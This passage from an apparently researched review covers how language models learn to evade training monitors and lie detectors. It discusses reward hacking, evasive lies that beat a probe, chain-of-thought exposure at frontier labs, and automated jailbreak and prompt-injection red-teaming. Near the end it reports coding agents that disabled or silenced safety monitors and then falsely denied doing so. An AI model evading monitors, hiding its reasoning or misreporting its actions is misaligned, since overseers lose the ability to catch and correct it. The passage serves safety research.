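The formula above depends on how often the model can succeed honestly, which suggests that easier problems might also reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues assembled easier training sets of the same size. On the easiest, which the untrained model solved 49% of the time, 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, compared with all of them on the standard set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later across monitored and unmonitored runs. To check whether easier problems merely delayed hacking, they doubled the length of the easy runs to 800 steps and saw almost no change.

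Lyu and colleagues found a sharper version of this effect when they compared 12 pairs of runs that were matched except for the problems, which were hard in one run and easy in the other. Exploitation occurred in seven of the runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones. Judges accepted the planted patterns equally often in both, but an accepted exploit had a larger advantage on hard problems because GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question. Most other answers to a hard problem fail, so the exploit's advantage was 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where many other answers were correct, it was only 0.7 to 0.8. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, but the gap in advantage remained when the researchers looked at one source alone.

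Developers can't always follow this advice. They often train on hard problems precisely because the model has nothing left to learn from easy ones.

### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then tried their remedies together on two other tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some of the hardest questions, and used either a stronger judge or a probe with screening.

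In the medical task, patients' questions ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. An answer earned 1 point for matching a physician's reply and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. Without a monitor, the model learned to agree. The basic probe penalty didn't help, and the basic judge helped a little. With the changes, the probe cut the hacking rate by 22.4 points and the judge cut it by 23.2, down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe reduced performance by 1.2 points, and the judge didn't reduce it.

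The improved probe was not very accurate. At its new threshold it caught 75% of hacks in a test set but also flagged 48% of the other answers. It worked as a screen because discarding good answers did less harm than letting bad ones through.

The other task was to write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward added up scores for detail, correctness and quality, but counted detail twice. The unmonitored model learned to fill its paragraphs with invented facts, and its average correctness score fell from 0.23 before training to 0.11. The basic monitors made no difference. The improved judge eliminated hacking, a drop of 86.2 points. Correctness rose to 0.32, still well below the 0.49 the model reached when detail counted only once.

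The improved probe mostly failed, reducing hacking by only 9 points. It caught 68% of hacks in a test set but only about 30% of those that appeared in training. Two of the remedies, screening and easier questions, made its results slightly worse.

All these results come from one small model, which the researchers chose partly so that others could afford to repeat the work. A larger model might find subtler ways past a monitor, and Wong and colleagues think probes for it may be harder to train. Each task also had a single loophole that the researchers knew about and could label. They used that knowledge to set the monitors' thresholds on answers that included hacks from models that had already learned to exploit the loophole. A developer facing an unknown loophole has no such examples. Wong and colleagues suggest instead setting the probes' threshold from the false alarm rate in the first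 15 to 20 training steps, before hacking begins.

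## Lie detectors in training: when models became honest and when they evaded

In the coding task, models penalised by a probe usually learned to evade it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a similar probe to discourage lying. Some runs produced mostly honest models and others mostly deceptive ones. In all of these runs, an undetected lie scored higher than the truth.

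### Labelling answers with a lie detector

Developers often train chat models on people's preferences between two answers. A reviewer in a hurry may prefer a pleasant lie to an awkward truth. Checking the facts leads reviewers to reject the lie, but it costs more. Cundy and Gleave studied Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), which uses a lie detector to select the answers that get this more expensive check.

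The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 invented conversations. Each contains background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts in the conversation, so the researchers always knew which answer was the lie.

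The procedure had four steps:

1. They trained the detector on 5% of the pairs. It is a linear probe that reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, at the end of each answer.
2. They ran the detector on 58,500 other pairs and gave every answer a reward: 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught.
3. They turned the rewards into simulated preferences. No people took part in this step.
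4. They trained the model on those preferences, then asked GPT-4o to judge whether its answers to new questions were deceptive.

For the third step they put these rewards into the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for people's choices between two clips. A missed lie therefore beats the truth in about 73% of comparisons and a caught lie in about 12%. (The paper gives 5% for caught lies, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

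The detector had no other role in training. In the GRPO runs, a separate reward model learned to predict the preferences, and its scores served as the policy's reward.

### When lying should have stopped paying

Let $t$ be the detector's true positive rate. If it missed lies at random, a lie would earn on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

The truth always earns a reward of 1, so it would be the better choice whenever the detector caught more than a third of lies. The preferences give nearly the same threshold. If the detector caught a share $t$ of lies, lies would win $0.73(1-t) + 0.12t$ of the comparisons, which drops below half once $t$ passes about 38%. Above that point, a reward model that couldn't distinguish missed lies from caught ones should score the truth higher.

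The trained models kept lying at much higher detection rates. With GRPO, more than 85% of answers were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 75% of lies, although an appendix to the paper gives the threshold for honesty as nearer 60%. The table shows three of the trained policies, which Cundy and Gleave compared on the same 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Average reward for a lie if misses were random | Trained model's answers that were lies |
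|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO (explained below) | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

If the detector had missed lies at random, telling the truth would have been the better choice in all three rows. But its misses had a pattern, as in the worked example of the coding monitor, and the one-third threshold applies to each style of lie separately. Suppose a detector catches 70% of lies overall but only 10% of evasively worded lies. An average lie earns −0.1, but an evasively worded one earns 1.7.

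Training has to find such a pattern before it can exploit it, and the reward model made this possible. It could learn which kinds of lie had tended to win comparisons, then give the policy a high score for writing more of them. Cundy and Gleave built the reward model from the same Llama model whose activations the detector read, so the features the detector relied on were probably available to the reward model too, which would have helped it learn the pattern.

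The detector read the *original* model's activations even when it scored a trained policy's answers, so the policy could get past it only by changing the text, not by shifting its own activations as the coding model did under a probe. Many of the evasive answers were vague or partly true. In one example, the background facts stated that a museum exhibit about a company was fabricated, and a user asked whether anyone had independently verified the exhibit's claims. A GRPO-trained policy answered that no one had, but attributed the claims to the company's published goals. The detector assigned this answer a lie probability of about two in a million.

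Many lies from the policy in the table's second row scored below the detector's threshold but well above honest answers. With a lower threshold, the detector would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

### Detector accuracy

A more accurate detector leaves the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. Out of 58,500 lies, a detector that catches 60% misses 23,400, and one that catches 99% misses 585.

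Cundy and Gleave measured this effect with a stronger reward model, trained on the true rewards instead of the noisier preferences. When the detector caught 60% of lies, this reward model recognised about 70% of the missed ones. When the detector caught 88%, it recognised only about 35%. Cundy and Gleave point out that this effect can't be the whole explanation. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the reward model's recognition of missed lies rose from 35% to 55%, but the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25% to about 90%. One possible reason for the jump is that once the reward model scores even one style of lie above the truth, reinforcement learning can make that style the policy's usual answer.

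With the ordinary reward model, policies became honest only when the detector caught more than about 60% of lies. With the stronger reward model, that threshold rose to about 75%. The stronger model made evasion easier, even though better reward models are normally an improvement.

Catching more lies also meant flagging more truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 91% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of truthful answers, but to catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. Those figures are for conversations like the ones it was trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had told and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of cases. The detectors barely beat models that were simply told to spot lies, and larger models given such instructions often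 beat the detectors.

### The strength of the KL penalty

With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the KL penalty determined the result. When its coefficient β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, but deception fell towards zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, β made much less difference, presumably because the reward model had learned little about the missed lies.

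A lie that the detector misses earns one point more than the truth, so the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is about 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 (the value in most of the runs) and about 485 million at β = 0.05. A real run may never reach these limits, but they show how quickly the penalty's protection disappears as β falls. At β = 0.001, nearly every answer followed one stilted template, which a person would notice after reading a few.

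The penalty favours honesty only if the reference model is fairly honest. Llama had already been trained to be honest, but it still lied in 22% of its answers to these questions. Some of those lies came in scenarios where outsiders had supposedly forced the assistant to lie. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a strong penalty.

### Exploration

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same preferences without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The method is *off-policy*, meaning it trains on answers that someone else wrote in advance and never scores the model's own.

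DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, a model that lied as often as the preferences favoured lying would lie about 23% of the time. The DPO model in the table lied 15% of the time. This suggests that it learned the general preference for or against lying, but little about which lies the detector missed. Changing β had no clear effect on how often the model lied.

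GRPO gave the policy many more chances to find an evasion, because the reward model scored eight of the policy's own answers to each question. The policy could sample a style of lie that scored well and refine it in later batches, whereas it cannot learn an evasion that it never samples. It doesn't have to sample the whole evasion at once. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, points out that reinforcement learning can move gradually towards a deceptive plan if a partial version already earns some reward.

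Exploration is a good explanation for the gap between the two methods, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because DPO also does without the reward model. Switching to DPO has a drawback too, since on-policy methods, which train on the model's own answers, usually produce better models, which is why developers use them.

### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. They thought larger models could do better because detectors get more accurate as models grow. But larger models could also do worse, because larger reward models learn from fewer examples, so a few missed lies might be enough to reveal the detector's blind spot.

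*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up from a team that includes Cundy and Gleave. The team ran the scheme on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion, using an on-policy method related to GRPO. They adjusted the KL coefficient during training so that every model ended up about the same distance from its reference model.

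Larger models told fewer undetected lies. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and noisier for Qwen. The team had the resources for only a few runs at the largest size.

The way lies were counted partly explains why the rate is as high as 14% when the detector misses only one lie in a hundred. To compare runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if it scored above 0.999, a stricter threshold than the 99% detector used during labelling. Some of the lies counted as undetected would therefore have set off the detector used in training.

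As feared, larger reward models favoured undetected lies over honest answers more strongly at detection rates of 80% and below. But the larger reference models already lied less, and the KL limit kept the policies close to them. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the honesty of the reference model and the preferences of the reward model had effects of comparable size. The good results for larger models therefore depend on the KL limit, which developers may choose to relax. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that their limit allowed policies to move further from the reference model than one published training run did, but that it may be tighter than in very aggressive runs.

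Retraining the probe on the trained policy's own activations hardly changed the rate of undetected lies, so a developer can't count on retraining to catch the lies the original probe missed.

False alarms were a bigger practical problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors set to catch 90% of lies. One trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on other collections of lies flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest Llama answers and 43% to 67% of honest Qwen answers. At the upper end, most honest answers would go to the expensive reviewer, which removes the reason for having a detector.

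### Should developers train with detectors at all?

One argument for using a lie detector in training is that it catches more lies for the same number of expensive checks. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, a tenth of them lies. Finding 300 lies to train a detector takes about 3,000 checks. If the detector catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truthful answers, reviewing everything it flags takes another 15,000. Spending the same 18,000 checks at random would cover only 15% of the answers. If an undetected lie earns a reward of 2 and a caught one earns −1, a lie would then earn 1.55 on average, more than the truth. With the detector, it would earn −0.4. This advantage lasts only as long as the model doesn't learn to fool the detector. Cundy and Gleave expect the savings to tempt developers anyway, so they think it is better to study publicly when the method is safe.

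Another argument is that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signs of good behaviour, as *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out. On this view, developers should decide which signs to train on and which to hold in reserve, without a blanket rule against training on any one kind.

The case for keeping detectors out of training is that they are most valuable for checking models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique" because developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. A model that has learned to evade them is worse than one that lies openly, because its clean results mislead the people who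 check it.

Byrnes thinks this is right for language models, but describes a design that might escape it, in which one part of the system holds beliefs and another evaluates plans. A detector would read the beliefs, but the resulting reward would update only the evaluating part, so nothing would directly push the beliefs to become unreadable. Cundy and Gleave's setup is slightly similar, since training could not alter how the frozen original model represented a given text. The policy could still evade the detector by changing which text it wrote.

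*When should we train against a scheming monitor* tries to turn the disagreement into a calculation. Training could produce an aligned model, a misaligned model that the monitor catches, or a misaligned model that it misses. Suppose the chances are 30%, 60% and 10%. If penalties simply eliminate the second kind, the chance of an aligned model rises to 75%, but the chance of an undetectable misaligned one rises from 10% to 25%. To stop that second number from rising, training must also improve the odds of aligned over undetectable models by a factor of at least

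$$R = 1 + \frac{P(\text{misaligned, caught})}{P(\text{aligned})}$$

which is 3 in this example. The more misbehaviour the monitor finds across different training runs, the better training has to generalise before it is worth the risk.

Nobody knows how to measure $R$ in advance. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that it depends on more than the monitor, because with the same 68% detector, changing β took the model from about 90% undetected lies to almost none. A commenter on the post objected that estimating $R$ requires other monitors whose errors are independent of the first monitor's, which developers don't have, and that training could ruin the one they do have. The post's author replied that there is little use in repeatedly watching the same frequent, minor failures.

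Cundy and Gleave recommend training with a detector only if it catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data, preferably with an off-policy method and a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model. They also advise keeping a separate monitor out of training, as they did with GPT-4o in their own experiments. The deceptive policies nearly always got past the detector used in labelling, but GPT-4o exposed them by comparing their answers with the facts in the conversation. A judge can't make that comparison when a model lies about something only it knows, and neither study tested that kind of lie.

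## Evidence from frontier models

Researchers designed the language-model experiments in the last four sections to study evasion, mostly on models that outsiders can download and retrain. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, generally try to keep a model's reasoning from affecting its reward, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that they sometimes failed. These mistakes may have put much more capable models under the kind of pressure that made small models' reasoning obfuscated. Because neither company planned them as experiments, they provide much weaker evidence than the earlier studies.

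### Reward code that could read the reasoning

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of scientific and technical problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

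Anthropic had already reported a smaller error in February, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. In fewer than 0.01% of episodes, the reward was based partly on the model's reasoning. These episodes came disproportionately from late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

Reward code can have access to the model's reasoning without the reasoning affecting the reward, as when a program simply gives a point for the right figure in a spreadsheet. A preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, is more worrying. Suppose two attempts produce the same spreadsheet, but the reasoning in one mentions cheating. The preference model may score that attempt lower, and training will then make such reasoning less common. Anthropic says that preference models received the reasoning in some cases, but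 doesn't say how many.

Webull reported that Anthropic had disclosed another leak, which affected at least 2.7% of episodes for the later models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that new controls were meant to bring the figure below 0.1%.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, mainly criticizes Anthropic's procedures. Redwood argues that the company should have changed them after the smaller error. It also counts an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether to avoid training on reasoning. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such errors in advance would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

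The arithmetic supports Redwood on the larger error. Someone who inspected what the reward code received in 100 random episodes would have had a more than 99.9% chance of seeing at least one of the exposed 8%, but only about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood suggests another test that would work at scale, which is to change only the reasoning in an episode and see whether the reward changes. This would also distinguish harmless exposure from real pressure.

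Anthropic's position is close to Redwood's. Anthropic doesn't think the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview pose significant safety risks at that model's level of capability, but it concedes that they reflect a standard of rigour too low for more capable models. Redwood accepts that Anthropic's safety case relied little on readable reasoning, and doesn't regard the incidents as typical of the company's safety work.

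### What nobody can infer without a comparison model

Some of Anthropic's test results are consistent with the error having done damage. In one test, evaluators tell a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Opus 4.5, which is not among the models Anthropic lists as affected, mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. When the evaluators turned reasoning off, Opus 4.6 got past the monitor less often than Opus 4.5, in 16% of runs compared with 26%. Opus 4.6's improvement at hiding the side task was therefore specific to the reasoning text, where the error would have had its effect.

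In runs of this test with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. But it did only about as well as its predecessor on a second test of the same kind, and it was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic says the error plausibly had some effect on such abilities, but doesn't know whether the effect was significant.

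None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the error. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are different models, and any other change between them could have made the newer one more discreet. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of the same model with the error fixed and give both copies the same tests. It has not reported doing so. Without that comparison, nobody can infer either that the error made Claude's reasoning less open or that it was harmless.

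A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether control over reasoning is better in software engineering than in the three affected areas. That comparison would be easier to run, but a difference in either direction would be hard to interpret, because the areas differ in other ways and obfuscation can carry over from one task to another, as it did in the Qwen3 experiments.

Even a copy trained without the error might not be a reliable comparison. Anthropic starts training its models on reasoning written by earlier Claude models, which learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Both copies could therefore inherit a habit of leaving things out.

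Anthropic has better evidence against a private code in its models' reasoning. It trained one version of Opus 4.6 on the original reasoning and another on paraphrases of it. Paraphrasing would have erased most messages hidden in the choice of words, but the two versions scored about the same on a mathematics competition. A similar test on Mythos Preview gave the same result. This suggests that the models' mathematical reasoning means what it appears to mean, though the test can't detect reasoning that the models never wrote down.

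Anthropic says that it does not train directly against the monitors that watch for reward hacking during training. It did, however, test one of their main components by having Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacks to make them less likely to be caught. A single attempt never brought a hack below the level that Anthropic treats as a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic calls the repeated-attempt test unrealistically adversarial because the monitor is not part of the reward, but the result is still a good argument for keeping the monitor out of the reward.

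### The comparison OpenAI made

OpenAI made a similar mistake and investigated it more directly. It built a system to detect training on reasoning and ran it on past training runs. It found that some of its graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) had been able to read the chain of thought. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's analysis before publication.

OpenAI thought the damage was small for two main reasons. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and the models' monitorability score, the measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same score. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons at greater length.

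Redwood's reviewer found this fairly convincing and wrote that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused him. His remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's measurements to detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and the grader penalized it only in those episodes. The grader scored 1.5% of all episodes, so the penalty would apply to 1.5 in every 100,000. (Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, which looks like a mistake.) The model could learn not to mention such goals without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score wouldn't change.

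The scale of frontier training makes tiny effects harder to dismiss. Redwood supposes that the whole run used ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If the grader's access to reasoning changed its verdict 1% of the time, on 1.5% of the data, the pressure would still cover 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI tested part of this worry by deliberately putting pressure on reasoning. All but one of its experiments applied pressure to more samples than any of the released models had received, and the properties OpenAI looked at did not change substantially. Redwood replies that rare admissions of bad motives might be more sensitive to training than those properties were, though it puts the chance of training suppressing such admissions at perhaps 3%.

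A rerun is much better evidence than a comparison between two generations of a model, and the rerun for GPT-5.4 Instant is evidence against a large effect. But we can only find a change with a comparison model if someone thinks to measure it.

### Control over the reasoning text

Developers have also begun to measure whether a model *could* disguise its reasoning if told to. A team from OpenAI and several universities built more than 13,000 tasks in which a model must solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction. In the results the team published in March 2026, 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, as Shivam reported in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept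 breaking it. OpenAI took the low scores as good news for monitoring.

Later in the year GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9%, according to Financial Express, which took the figure from OpenAI's system card. This score can't be compared directly with the March range, because the March figures are each model's overall score, while 60.9% covers only reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. OpenAI had found that control drops quickly as models reason for longer, so a model could get a higher overall score just by writing less.

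Financial Express also gives figures for two earlier models in the same length band, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Model | Reasoning texts that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The rise is too steep for length to explain. Even at equal length, though, the models may be solving problems of different difficulty. A model that needs fewer words may write 1,000 tokens only on hard problems, whereas an older model writes that much on easy ones.

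A model's ability to avoid a word on request doesn't show that it can hide a plan. In some tests in OpenAI's November 2026 study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor, Inc. Russia reported. The researchers therefore treat control as an indirect sign of risk.

Other tests of GPT-6 Astra are closer to the conditions a monitor faces. When told that someone was monitoring its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less of it, and its monitorability fell further when researchers told it to evade the monitor. Because people supplied the information or the instruction, these tests measure what the model can do, not what training taught it to do unprompted. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also counted about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6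 Sol. That is encouraging, but if the monitor relied partly on reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning contained less for the monitor to flag.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that recent models solve harder problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics result, described earlier, is one example. In a simulation, recent models also got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. The institute doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

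OpenAI's November study, by Wang and colleagues, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage before anyone rewards a model for solving tasks. A plausible explanation is that a better base model can do in a single pass what a weaker one needs several written steps to do. If so, a developer could never use a monitor's output in the reward and still end up with a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

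A monitor can miss more violations when it sees a model's full reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of a security simulation where GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't state how many records the comparison included or why the monitor got worse. The reasoning may have contained persuasive excuses, as did the comments in some of the hacked programs shown to the judges that Wong and colleagues tested. The two models are also closely related and may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, a restriction that the institute says made its evaluations less effective.

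Frontier models' reasoning is still informative, though. Exame also reports that six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, but in only 5% to 24% of the episodes researchers examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model that had learned to leave such suspicions out of its reasoning would not produce these figures.

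### Training pressure or general capability?

The evidence that growing capability is the cause is strongest for unwritten reasoning, which is linked to pretraining. The institute's mathematics tests also measure a skill that has little to do with hiding anything. Developers' choices matter too. The November study lists architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power as causes alongside growing capability. OpenAI's earlier work found that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, so developers have a financial reason to choose the larger one.

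Model size alone explains the other trends poorly. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps *more* closely, regardless of post-training (the training that comes after pretraining). This is compatible with the mathematics results if larger models depend on the steps they write but can solve more problems without writing any. In the March data, larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but the effect tapered off at larger sizes, and control fell with more post-training. The jump from 16.1% to 60.9% doesn't follow from either pattern, and its cause is unknown.

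Training can also raise or lower a model's monitorability without changing its size. When Anwar and colleagues applied their repair method to models that nobody had degraded, monitors got better at predicting safety-relevant behaviour from the models' reasoning on three benchmarks, and so did probes. Misbehaviour also seems to depend more on training than on capability. According to Help Net Security, stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, and the institute attributes this to differences in how developers trained and aligned them.

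Training pressure therefore remains a good candidate explanation for why models of similar ability differ in what they write. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training in effect optimizes against the reasoning. He doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main reason, and if he is right, fixing the reward code would leave most of the problem in place. Claude sometimes reasons in its visible output, which graders are supposed to see, so penalizing the output can also affect the reasoning, a possibility Anthropic mentions too.

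This is informed opinion, and no one has published the comparison that would test it. The frontier evidence does not include a run in which a large commercial model kept misbehaving and became less readable *because* a monitor's verdict lowered its reward. The accidents could have produced that result, and the small-model experiments are a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but monitorability would probably have declined somewhat without the accidents.

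### Agents that switched off monitoring during ordinary work

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its coding agents, while doing routine engineering, disabled without being asked part of the monitoring meant to catch AI misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes the incidents, based on OpenAI's report.

In one incident, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from feedback in a Slack channel and told it not to post any messages there. The agent ended up suppressing a monitor's alerts as well. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

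The other case involved GPT-6 Astra, which was copying part of a software system from an existing example. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. The finished version ran without a monitor and included a test requiring the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it hadn't.

OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, and no automatic system stopped the runs. OpenAI has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new, unmonitored deployment.

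These agents turned off or silenced their monitors, whereas the models in the training experiments left the monitor running and changed its input. There is also no evidence that OpenAI penalised the agents with these monitors during training, and an agent that had never encountered a monitor there could still remove one because it was in the way. A narrower explanation is that both agents took their instructions too literally, reading a ban on messages as a ban on alerts and a request to copy an example as a reason to leave out whatever the example lacked. This explanation fits Astra's false answer less well.

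OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation for this behavior". It wants to know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade monitoring in particular. To find out, it plans to rerun the agents from the same point, examine their internal activations and build paired evaluations. One pair might differ only in whether the inconvenient component is a safety monitor or an ordinary logging tool. If agents dropped both equally often, carelessness would be the more likely explanation.

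OpenAI has instructed the automated reviewer that checks its internal coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down any workload that lacks an adequate case for how it is monitored. As Help Net Security describes them, these measures stop actions but do not lower a model's reward. If OpenAI later used the reviewer's verdicts as a training penalty, the reviewer would face the same optimization pressure as the monitors in the laboratory experiments.

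## Do trained attackers find what human red teams miss?

In most of the experiments so far, a model learned to get past a monitor while training for something else. Developers also deliberately train language models to make other systems fail, then fix the weaknesses this reveals. Human red teams have long looked for such weaknesses by hand, and since 2025 companies and researchers have reported that automated attackers are better at finding them.

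"Better than humans" can mean that an attacker succeeds more often, that each success takes fewer resources, or that it finds kinds of attack people had not found. Only the last would show that human red teams have a blind spot, because an attacker could break every system in a test with a well-known trick.

Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions in text that has no authority over the model, such as a web page or email it reads while working for someone else, hoping the model will follow them.

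### Success rates

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against these attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tried fixed lists of known attacks or automated methods that took no account of the defence. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

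Some of these attacks came from a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Others came from a search in which an off-the-shelf model repeatedly revised a pool of candidates and an algorithm kept the most promising. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes. The search and the competition shared 29 scenarios, all from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks such as handling email and calendars. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario, while the people collectively succeeded in all 29.

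An appendix to the paper explains why this comparison between people and the search is hard to make. A scenario counted as a human success if even one of up to about 500 people succeeded, whereas the search got one run. If each of 200 people had a 2% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them succeeded. The best person who attempted all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75% of them, about two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two people who attempted them all. Nasr and colleagues expect the search would have done better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

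People also differ in skill and spread their effort unevenly, so success per submission is an even worse measure. In one challenge, 9% of submissions against a Gemini model succeeded without a defence and 24% succeeded with one. The rate was probably higher with the defence because different people were submitting, or because the same people had learned what worked, since the defence itself can hardly have helped them.

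Nasr and colleagues also used the reinforcement-learning attacker on some defences and the human participants on others, with no overlap. The 69% and 100% figures compare people with a search, so they don't show whether a *trained* attacker would have done better than either.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in data from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9% of the challenges they tried, compared with 63.1% for those who mixed automated and manual work and 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

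"Automated" here usually means that a person ran a script, so this isn't a test of trained attackers either. Users also chose their own methods, and someone who writes a script is probably more skilled and determined than someone who sends three messages, gives up, and is counted as a manual failure. The classification adds to this problem by treating sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so the data partly show that people who keep trying succeed more often.

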